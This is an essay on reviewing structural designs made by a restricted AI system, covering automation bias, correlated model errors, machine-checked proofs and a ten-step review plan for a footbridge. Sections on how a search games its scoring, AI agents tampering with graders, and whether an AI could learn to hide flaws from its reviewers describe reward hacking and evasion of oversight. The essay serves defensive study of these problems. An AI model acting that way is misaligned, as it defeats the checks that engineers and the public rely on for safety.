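The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* likewise recommends telling clients about the use of AI and having a senior engineer review any design it produces. It also recommends that firms be able to withdraw an unsafe tool and trace other projects where it may have made the same error. Ordinary checking rarely needs this precaution because an engineer's slip usually affects one project, while a fault in an AI model could affect every project the firm has used it for.

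Using AI for design may also reduce the supply of good checkers in the long term. Rustell (2026), in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, argues that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in one designed by AI. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, expects the damage to be gradual and hard to see, because a firm's work may look adequate for years while its engineers understand less and less of it. Neither paper provides measurements, but the argument is plausible and the remedies would take little effort. Rustell suggests that graduates do a check themselves before they see the AI's answer, and the Institution of Structural Engineers would keep these tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process.

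### When people trust the output too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Someone checking a bridge designed by an AI could make the first by accepting a beam that is too small, or the second by never looking at a joint that the AI's report leaves out.

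The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft, then saw advice that sometimes contradicted their answer. One group followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Those rates are fairly low, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The aircraft experiment did not measure errors of omission, which may be the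 greater danger in a design check.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

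This is fairly encouraging for bridge checking, since the checker is an expert with a professional reputation to lose. But a checker who has too little time or money is in much the same position as the online workers. At Florida International University, the checker had a reduced fee and a shortened timetable, and did not check the joints.

An AI designer can usually explain its design fluently, but the explanation may not help the checker. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For a large bridge, a proper check takes nearly as much work as the original calculation. The checker should therefore calculate first and read the AI's explanation afterwards, as the British ban on exchanging calculation sheets already requires between firms.

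A human checker can criticise an AI's design without worrying about offending the designer. Engineers Europe describes a class at Dublin City University in which students criticised AI-written text more honestly than they criticised other students' anonymous work. But at first they found it hard to tell whether the AI-written text was any good.

### AI models that calculate and judge

A language model can attempt a structural calculation by writing out the answer or by writing and running a short program. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) compares the two methods on eight beam problems and finds that the program is much more reliable. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but a program is still easier to check because an engineer can read the formula and run it again with different numbers.

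Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, tested what happens when a language model decides whether a design is acceptable. In their system, a language model proposes changes to a building, such as adding a wall or a stiffer core. A physics engine, an ordinary program that calculates forces and movements, then tests each version against the building code's wind and earthquake rules, and the system accepts only designs that pass.

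They then gave the decision to a language model and kept everything else the same. The model accepted 49% of the designs, but only 21% complied, so 58% of its acceptances were wrong. For a stronger, separate model, the figure was 57%.

The test was hard because the judge was given the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but none of the physics engine's results. It was in the position of an engineer who reads a design without doing any calculations. A model that wrote and ran its own analysis would probably do much better. The result is good evidence against asking a chatbot whether a building looks safe, but only weak evidence against AI checkers in general.

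The physics engine's checks were also incomplete. In one set of runs, 91% of the final designs passed its code checks, but only 36% also passed further tests with recorded earthquakes, wind over time, and a buildability rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. The system often made a building stronger by thickening its columns, which shortened the clear spans until the beams broke the rule. When Jiang and colleagues built the rule into the search, the share of designs that passed everything rose to 45%. They acknowledge that the further tests used the same physical model as the engine, so none of the checks would have caught an error in that model.

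### Reading drawings

Builders work from drawings, so an AI checker has to read them too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the question, they averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

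Counting mugs is similar to counting bolts or reinforcing bars. If a model read each detail correctly 97% of the time, it would misread about six on a drawing with 200. However, the exam was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its scores are not error rates for engineering drawings. The drop from about 97% to 86% is more useful to a reviewer, because it suggests having the model read each drawing several times and querying any detail on which the readings differ.

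*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 107 complete engineering drawings. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 53% of the questions correctly. In a sample of errors, 47% came from failing to work out how parts of the drawing related to each other, and 12% came from misreading a local detail. The test did not include GPT-6 or any Claude model, and newer models may well score higher.

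*Enginuity* (2026) points to the same weakness. Models could usually find the labelled parts in diagrams from American military manuals, but were poor at describing the parts and reasoning about them. A reader of the Hyatt drawings who had correctly noted the size of every rod and nut would still have missed the problem unless they also saw that the lower rod now hung from the beam.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the model receives the drawing. Li and colleagues gave four models overlapping close-ups along with the full sheet, and their average score rose from 36% to 49%. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) leaves measurement to conventional programs and uses the AI model only to interpret their output.

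An AI checker could avoid most of this by taking the dimensions from the designer's digital model. Someone would then have to confirm that the drawings match the digital model, because the builders will follow the drawings.

### Different models, same mistakes

Comparing two answers can't reveal an error that both share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

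Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

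Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing score,

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. The expected figure is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were independent.

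Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 91% instead, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. They would then both be wrong on 5.5% of questions rather than 1%, so the second model would miss more than half of the first one's errors.

Goel and colleagues refined the score to also account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike. Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a version of the test with known answers.

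These models are now old, and multiple-choice questions differ from structural design. A bending moment can be wrong in many ways, so two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong figure by accident. They could still do so by making the same mistaken assumption, such as that the walkway beam's supports are rigid. IStructE sensibly advises against using the designer's language model for checking, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a model from another company may still share many of its mistakes.

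A client can test this by planting errors that the designing model is known to have made and counting how many the proposed checker finds. A model that catches most ordinary errors but few of these is a poor choice of checker.

For now, AI models are more useful for finding possible errors in a design than for approving it. If a model flags a joint as having no calculation behind it, an engineer can confirm that in a few minutes. A review that finds no errors is weak evidence that the design is sound unless the engineer knows which errors the model tends to miss. IStructE allows designers to use a language model in a similar way, to look for omissions in their own reasoning before a human engineer checks the work.

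### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a program that examines a mathematical argument one step at a time. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes both the claim and its proof in a formal language. Lean's core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author or follow the argument.

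In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Kelly and colleagues mention the proof among recent advances at the limits of what AI can do.

The proof correctly shows that the speed becomes infinite in the equations. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before then. An engineering proof likewise applies to a real structure only as far as its equations describe that structure.

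The correct formula gave the ten-metre walkway beam a capacity of about 371 kNm. An engineer could ask an AI designer to prove that this exceeds the bending moment for any load up to 20 kilonewtons per metre. The largest such moment is 250 kNm, so the claim is true and Lean would accept a proof of it. But if the engineer had set that load limit forgetting that the public would use the walkway, a crowd could still overload the beam.

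Lean would also accept a proof based on the wrong formula. The weaker beam from the faulty spreadsheet can resist a moment of only about 248 kNm, and the real moment is 250 kNm. If someone had defined the moment as *wL*² ÷ 12, the result would be 167 kNm, and Lean would confirm that the beam was strong enough. Making the AI derive the formula from the balance of forces would remove that error. An engineer would still have to specify how the supports behave, and Lean could not check whether the real ones behave that way.

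A wrong physical rule causes the same problem. An AI could have correctly proved that a wall of the Sleipner base met the Norwegian code, and the wall might still have broken because the code overestimated its shear resistance.

A human checker therefore doesn't need to review a machine-checked proof, but does have to study the claim it proves and every definition in that claim. The checker should also have Lean list the axioms that the proof relies on, because an author can add a false assumption and prove almost anything from it. Reading the claim instead of the proof saves a lot of work when the claim is short and the proof is long. For a whole bridge, the claim would have to describe every member, joint, load and stage of construction, so it might be nearly as long as the design.

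Formal proof suits software better, since the code determines most of what a program does. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be unsafe. A proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented the two 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing's design let the system act on data from a single sensor.

### Physical tests

People can sometimes find out whether a design works without understanding it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory tests of new proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target, according to the Chinese news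 report 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though the two projects' targets may not have been equally difficult.

A failure rate of 89% would be absurd in most kinds of engineering, but here it hardly matters. A protein that does not bind costs a little money and hurts nobody. If each design has a 10.9% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

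1 − 0.891^*n*.

With 20 designs that comes to about 90%, and with 40 to about 99%. The scientists can keep the proteins that bind and throw away the rest without knowing why most of them failed.

The test shows only whether a protein binds to its target. A protein that does may also bind to something else in the body, or break down too quickly to be useful. A company that wanted to make a medicine from such a protein would need many more tests, and would want to know how the protein works.

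Engineers can't test bridge designs by building 322 bridges and keeping the 35 that stand. Jiang and colleagues make a similar contrast with software, where a developer can replace a faulty program within seconds. Most large bridges are also one of a kind, but under the rule for testing a trained model, engineers would have to test about 3,000 copies of the same bridge without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail.

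Engineers can test a finished bridge by loading it with lorries, but this shows only that it can carry those lorries on that day, not how it will cope with a once-in-a-century storm or fifty years of rust. The test also leaves the safety factor unknown, because the only way to measure a bridge's full strength is to load it until it breaks. The Sleipner base in effect went through such a test when it sank.

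Testing a single part is much cheaper and can reveal a lot. If someone had tested a copy of the Hyatt's approved connection before construction, as NBS did after the collapse, it would have failed at about 20 kips instead of the 34 kips the code implied. The test would have revealed the weak connection before anyone changed the rods, even if no one had noticed that the calculation was missing. Parts like this are worth testing when an AI has designed them, particularly if the design is unfamiliar.

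Engineers should decide in advance which results would stop the work. Removing the supports from the Florida footbridge amounted to a load test, but FIGG treated the resulting crack as something to seal. If the parties had agreed beforehand on the widest crack they would accept, FIGG would have found it harder to dismiss this one.

### Which errors each kind of checker can find

The table assumes that human and AI checkers have enough time and do their own calculations. It leaves out flaws that a designer has tailored to escape a particular check.

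| Error | Human engineer | Another AI model | Machine-checked proof | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in a calculation | Likely to find it | Likely, if it writes and runs its own program | Certain, if the claim and definitions are right | Only if the part fails under the test load |
| Wrong load path on a drawing | Likely, if the engineer traces the forces | Unreliable | Cannot find it, unless the claim describes the drawing exactly | Likely, if the test uses a copy of the part as drawn |
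| Load missing from the specification | Possible, if the engineer asks how people will use the structure | Possible, but it may make the same omission as the designer | Cannot find it | Only if someone thinks to apply that load |
| Wrong physical model or code formula | Possible, with experience of similar structures | Possible, but it may have learned the same formula | Cannot find it | Likely, if the test is full-scale and realistic |
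| Mistake common to many AI models | Likely, if the engineer calculates before seeing the AI's answer | Unlikely | Certain if it is in the reasoning; cannot find it in the claim | Likely, if it affects the result of the test |
| Damage that builds up over decades | Possible | Possible | Only if the claim includes the damage | Unlikely in a short test |

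## Which practices transfer to a restricted AI's designs

Engineers developed these checking practices for human designers, about whom they could assume a lot. Seven of those assumptions matter most, and several are false for a restricted AI.

| What the check takes for granted | Is it true of a restricted AI? | What happens to the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are honest, so they fall without regard to the check | Not if a search kept whatever passed the check | Needs changing: keep some checks out of the search |
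| The checker can follow the design | Only if people insist on it | Transfers, if reviewers reject what they cannot follow |
| The codes cover designs of this kind | Often not | Needs changing: analyse the whole structure and test new details |
| Designer and checker err differently | Only if they share no simulator or model | Transfers, with stricter separation of tools |
| The designer can answer questions | Technical ones only | Needs changing: people must supply the design intent |
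| The designer fears the consequences | No | Fails: a person has to take responsibility |
| Designs arrive slowly | No | Fails, unless people change what they check or limit the output |

Most of the other assumptions depend on the assumption that errors are honest. A tired engineer forgets a load or copies a wrong number regardless of what the checker will examine, so the checker has a fair chance of finding the mistake. A computer search can remove that chance even if nobody intends it to.

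### How a search finds the gaps in a check

Many design programs generate candidates, score each with an automatic check, keep the best, vary them and repeat. This loop cannot distinguish a good design from one that the check wrongly scores as good.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), first presented at a conference in 1996, describes such a search. The goal was a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. A program generated 50 random settings for 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, loaded each onto the chip, played it ten tones and scored the output. Settings that scored higher had more offspring in the next generation, with small random changes. Each test took five seconds, and the search ran for two to three weeks.

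The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and many people thought the task impossible. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although its signal went nowhere. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A checker working from the circuit diagram would have concluded that these cells did nothing.

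The circuit also depended on the conditions of the test. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range the chip had gone through during the search, but made errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. On another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. The general lesson for reviewers is that a design may depend on anything the test held constant.

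Thompson's circuit performed its intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from similar searches, and in many of them the winning design failed to perform its intended task.

| What the researchers wanted | What scored well | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control software to brake an aircraft landing on a ship | A force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero | Computer arithmetic |
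| A system of lenses | A design with one lens over 20 metres thick | No limit on thickness |
| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Every atom at the same point | An energy model that allowed this |
| A repaired program for sorting numbers | A program that always returned an empty list | An empty list has nothing out of order |
| Digital organisms that could not evolve to reproduce faster | Organisms that stopped reproducing during the test | Test inputs that never changed |

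A human lens designer would never propose a 20-metre lens, so nobody had thought to forbid one. Lehman and colleagues point out that automatic scores often leave out what experts know without saying. The braking software is more worrying for engineers, because the load calculation itself failed and gave the force on the aircraft as zero.

These anecdotes were chosen from 90 submissions, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a search goes wrong. But the problem has persisted in newer systems. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add 26 accounts from modern machine learning. In some, the score was faulty, and in others the system exploited a bug in its training environment. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports the same problem with AlphaEvolve, a search system that uses language models. When the check tested a condition only at separate points,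 the system found solutions that exploited the approximation. For example, a function that must stay positive everywhere could dip below zero between two of those points.

The Sleipner designers accidentally underestimated the shear in a wall because they used a similar approximation. But a search that used the same software to score designs would tend to put the thinnest concrete where the software underestimated the force.

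Better scoring helps, but in another AlphaEvolve project, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), revising the scoring until it matched the mathematical goal took the most time.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) gives some reassurance. It gave 14 AI models long engineering tasks and found attempts to get the score without doing the work in only 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the files. However, these were general-purpose models, and the count covers only visible attempts to cheat. It would not include a design that passed because thousands of rounds of selection had favoured designs that exploit a flaw in the check.

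The formula used earlier for the share of accepted designs that are good shows how much selection matters. Suppose a check accepts 95% of good designs and only one bad design in 1,000. If half of a human designer's work is good, 99.9% of the accepted designs are good. If a search tries random candidates, of which only one in 10,000 is good, the share is

(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

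The check is no worse than before, but it now receives far more bad designs. Suppose the engineers keep back a second check that the search never used. If it also accepts 95% of good designs, and catches 99% of the bad ones that passed the first check, the share of accepted designs that are good rises to about 90%. The second check stays that useful only as long as the search doesn't use its results. The British ban on exchanging calculation sheets therefore matters even more when a search produces the designs.

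### Can a system exploit reviewers it knows nothing about?

If a restricted AI knows nothing about its reviewers' habits, it cannot tailor its designs to exploit them. The flaws in its designs will probably be mostly ones that the scoring software misses.

*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes the main objection, which is that repeatedly rejecting and repairing designs supplies some of the missing information. Selection by the test was enough to make the digital organisms stop reproducing, even though they had no model of the researcher who was testing them.

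A yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable. If reviewers accept 95% of designs, each decision reveals about 0.29 bits on average, so 1,000 decisions reveal fewer than 300 bits, which is about as much as 36 characters of plain text and too little to build a model of a person. But ten bits are enough to pick one version of a system out of 1,024, and the selected version may be the one whose flaws the reviewers miss.

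Thompson's search used about 250,000 scores. A review panel that rejects a few dozen designs a year exerts far less selection pressure, so the argument for the restriction holds fairly well for the first designs and weakens with each round of rejection and repair. Written comments weaken it faster, because an AI can learn more about its reviewers from a comment such as "The summary convinced me, so I did not read the joint calculations" than from hundreds of decisions without comments.

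Developers can slow this down by never training the system on review decisions. When reviewers find a flaw, the developers can correct the specification in purely technical terms, record how many versions the panel has rejected, and bring in new reviewers after several rounds. Ordinary engineering checks protect much less well against flaws that a system hides deliberately than against accidental ones, so nobody should rely on them alone where deliberate hiding is a serious possibility.

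### Designs that people can follow

Engineers should approve only work they understand, but applying this rule to a restricted AI's designs can mean rejecting efficient ones. Thompson's circuit probably used much less silicon than a human design would have, and a reviewer following the rule would have rejected it. The rule is still worth following for a bridge, because a bridge that costs 10% more is better than one that nobody can explain.

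*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would produce a tractable engineering theory of every device it designs, so that people could follow why the device works. The checker would still have to test the theory. If the theory implies that a certain brace carries almost no load, removing the brace from the checker's own model should change almost nothing. Thompson tested cells in a similar way, by fixing their values.

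A design that complies with all the codes may also still be unsafe. Engineers usually leave some spare strength by rounding sizes up and repeating the same section along a bridge. A program that minimises cost removes that spare strength. Dharna and colleagues describe something similar in the board game Diplomacy, where expert players keep a margin of safety and a trained system got better average results by using it up.

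For example, suppose that a part with no strength beyond the code's minimum has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given year, and that any such failure brings down the bridge. If these parts fail independently, a human design with five of them has a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 20,000, while an optimised design with 100 has a risk of about one in 1,000. Every part in both bridges passes the code, so the approving authority should ask for an analysis of the whole structure or for a set amount of spare strength.

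The rule about separate tools must also be stricter for AI designs. A system trained on a simulator has in effect searched it for weaknesses, so the checker must use a different simulator and avoid related AI models.

### Questions, consequences and design intent

A checker who is puzzled by a human designer's drawing can call the designer. A restricted AI could answer thousands of technical questions, such as what happens if a bearing jams, but it could not explain what the client meant by a vague phrase in the brief. Although the Engineer AI would include a component for discussing requirements with its user, that component would need some model of the user, which the restriction rules out. A human engineer therefore has to clarify the requirements. The checker should also confirm some of the AI's technical answers independently, because they come from the same simulator as the design.

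Fear of the consequences does not transfer. The engineers of the Hyatt Regency lost their licences, but a program has no licence to lose, so a named engineer must sign for the design and be free to refuse. One small benefit is that a program has no reputation to protect, unlike FIGG, which kept telling others that the cracks in its Florida bridge were safe.

Design intent is harder to replace. An experienced designer has heard fabricators complain and can guess which details they will want to change. At the Hyatt, that designer might have foreseen that somebody would split an awkward threaded rod in two. A designer with no model of builders cannot foresee such changes, and will probably produce more awkward details.

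People can write some of the builders' needs as geometric rules, such as 300 millimetres of clear space around every bolt and no piece longer than a lorry can carry. The AI can learn a little about human hands and vehicles from these rules, but nothing about how reviewers think. The rules cover only the difficulties that somebody remembers to list.

It would also help to calculate the effects of likely changes in advance. If a bridge has 200 connections and experienced builders name ten changes they might want at each, such as a smaller bolt or a different steel, that makes 2,000 analyses. A computer could run all of them, which no human designer would have time to do. The drawings could then mark which changes are forbidden. Otherwise, a builder could easily mistake a necessary part, like one of Thompson's unconnected cells, for waste and leave it out.

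### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to replace much of this judgement with proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system's output should have to pass through three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the output would affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

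Dalrymple and colleagues' world model, safety specification and verifier correspond roughly to a bridge's structural model, Approval in Principle and checker. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The weakest verifier gives no figure for safety, stronger ones run increasingly thorough tests, and the strongest produces a proof short enough for a person to read. A restricted AI could do some of the verification. They suggest training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns nothing about the world beyond mathematics and computer science.

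They acknowledge that a guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability *e* of being wrong in any one period, a guarantee over *n* periods holds with a probability of at least

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If the chance of error is 0.1% each year, a proof that a bridge is safe for 120 years would have at least an 89% chance of holding. A specification may also have to be highly accurate when a powerful search could exploit its errors, for the same reason that the lens designers needed a limit on thickness.

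Proponents of formal guarantees for AI cite figures that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while fewer than 0.4% now fail in ten years. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. But engineers achieved this with estimates, safety margins and checks rather than proofs, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of better theory than for the value of formal guarantees.

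Dickson makes a related criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which points out that structural models estimate how a bridge will behave and that nobody treats them as guarantees. Dickson's best example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it attacks the boldest claims and ignores modest ones, such as the claim that engineers could build a computer nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

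*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can be used to show correctly that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. After deployment, a monitor can compare the system's behaviour with the model and switch to a simpler backup if they diverge.

A cautious limit works well for some of the loads on a footbridge. Engineers don't have to predict where people will stand if the proof covers every possible arrangement of a dense crowd. Such a proof also suits a restricted AI, because it requires no knowledge of psychology. But a cautious limit protects only against effects that the model includes. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed sideways, and pedestrians made the swaying worse by adjusting their steps to it. The bridge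 was strong enough for the crowd, but a model that treated people only as a weight, however heavy, would not have revealed the problem. A bridge also can't switch to a backup, so the most its owner can do is close it.

Dalrymple later led a programme on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected, and broadened its proof tools instead. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says this change moved £18 million and makes cybersecurity the first application. Formally verified software on a piloted helicopter has withstood sustained attacks by testers, which is a good precedent. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on such safeguards less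 likely than before.

AI systems can now write very long machine-checked proofs, so the harder task, as Ammann notes, is auditing the specification and its assumptions. Physical models remain the weak point. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but says reliable abstractions of physical laws are hard to construct. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI that acts on physical things, reports that checks without physical trials overstate how often programs work in practice.

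For bridges, proof is most useful against the kind of gap that AlphaEvolve exploited. A proof has to cover every case, so it can show that a beam is strong enough for a load at any position, including positions between the test points.

### A review plan for a 60-metre footbridge

Suppose a restricted AI designs a steel truss footbridge over a motorway, three metres wide with a single 60-metre span. The span alone is long enough to require a checker from a separate organisation. The plan below keeps the British procedure and adds what is needed because the designer is an AI.

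1. **Fix the specification.** Before the system runs, engineers write down the loads, the limits and the stages of construction. A second group then looks for absurd designs that would comply, and trial runs on made-up sites can help them. *Evidence:* an Approval in Principle that says an AI will produce the design, and a list of the loopholes found, with the clause that closes each.
2. **Hold back part of the check.** The checker chooses software and load cases that the system has never used. *Evidence:* a dated list that the system's developers have not seen.
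3. **Freeze one design.** The developers record the version of the system, how many candidates it tried and how many designs earlier reviews rejected. *Evidence:* a single set of files, with a clean copy in the checker's hands.
4. **Trace the load.** An engineer sketches how the load reaches the ground before reading the system's explanation, then removes parts one at a time from a separate model. *Evidence:* a stated purpose for every part, and a list of the parts whose loss would bring down the bridge.
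5. **Calculate separately.** If the bridge weighs 12 kilonewtons per metre and a dense crowd adds 15, the total load is 27 × 60 = 1,620 kN, or 810 kN at each end. The greatest bending moment is 27 × 60² ÷ 8 = 12,150 kNm. If the trusses are three metres deep, their top members together carry about 12,150 ÷ 3 = 4,050 kN at the middle of the span, before safety factors. A full analysis then follows. *Evidence:* both sets of figures for every member and joint at every stage of construction, with an explanation for each large difference.
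6. **Change the conditions.** The checker moves loads to positions that the search did not test, divides the model more finely, jams a bearing and lowers one support by 20 millimetres. *Evidence:* no small change causes a large loss of strength.
7. **Check for swaying and bouncing.** As a rule of thumb, a simple span bounces about 18 ÷ √*s* times a second, where *s* is its sag in millimetres under its own weight. A sag of 80 millimetres gives about two bounces a second, close to the rate at which people take steps. *Evidence:* calculations of both vertical and sideways movement with people walking, and dampers if the bridge needs them.
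8. **Test unfamiliar joints.** A laboratory loads full-size copies until they break. *Evidence:* every copy reaches the required strength and breaks where the calculations predict.
9. **Ask the builders.** The fabricator and contractor list every change they would like, and the checker calculates the effects. *Evidence:* drawings that give the load on each connection and mark the forbidden changes.
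10. **Sign, build and measure.** A named engineer takes responsibility, and any later change goes back through approval. Before the opening, engineers load the bridge and have a crowd walk across it. *Evidence:* signed certificates, as-built drawings that match the approved ones, and movements within limits that everyone agreed beforehand.

If the design fails a step, the engineers should first ask whether the specification allowed the fault, rather than simply running the search again until a design passes. Once the developers have used the result of a held-back check to adjust the system, the checker needs a new check for the next attempt.

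Steps 2, 3 and 6 are the main additions to what a good checker would do for an unusual human design. They take little work compared with the separate calculation and the tests.

### A thousand designs a week

A full review like this would probably take several hundred hours. Even if simpler designs need only 40 hours each, a system that produces 1,000 a week creates

1,000 × 40 = 40,000 hours of checking a week,

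which would keep 1,000 people busy full time. With only 100 checkers, the backlog would grow by 900 designs a week and reach 46,800 after a year. Software firms already face this problem. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more code in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace.

**Sampling** needs the fewest people. Fifty checkers could examine 50 randomly chosen designs a week. But if ten of the 1,000 designs are dangerous, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of them. If all 50 pass, the rule for failure-free tests used earlier shows only that the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, so as many as 60 of the week's designs could still be dangerous. Sampling suits products that people can recall or replace. For bridges, it is best used to test whether a cheaper automatic check is working, with a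 rule that one serious error stops the whole batch.

**Standard design families** save more work without leaving most designs unexamined. Engineers check a type of bridge thoroughly once and set limits on its span, width, loads and ground conditions. They then confirm only that each later design stays within those limits. If 900 of the 1,000 designs belong to a family and need two hours each, while the other 100 need the full 40, checking takes 1,800 + 4,000 = 5,800 hours, or 145 checkers working 40 hours each.

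An error in a design family's rules recurs in every member. A search also tends to push designs towards the edges of the permitted range, where material is cheapest, so the original check has to cover the extremes. Six dimensions, each with a minimum and a maximum, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations of extremes to examine.

**A limit on output** is the simplest solution. If a hundred checkers can review 100 designs a week, the system produces no more than 100. People lose the benefit of the designs it would otherwise have produced, and managers will be tempted to raise the limit or shorten the checks when a queue forms.

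| Approach | Full-time checkers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 designs | 1,000 | Errors that a full check misses |
| Check a random 50 | 50 | Almost any error in the other 950 |
| Use standard families for 900 | 145, after the families are approved | An error in a family's rules, repeated in every member |
| Limit output to 100 | 100 | Errors that a full check misses, in a tenth as many designs |

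For structures that could kill people, it is probably best to use families for ordinary designs and strictly limit the number of other designs people request. The limit should apply to requests rather than reviews, because if the system produces 1,000 designs and engineers review the 100 with the highest scores, they will have selected the designs most likely to exploit a fault in the scoring.
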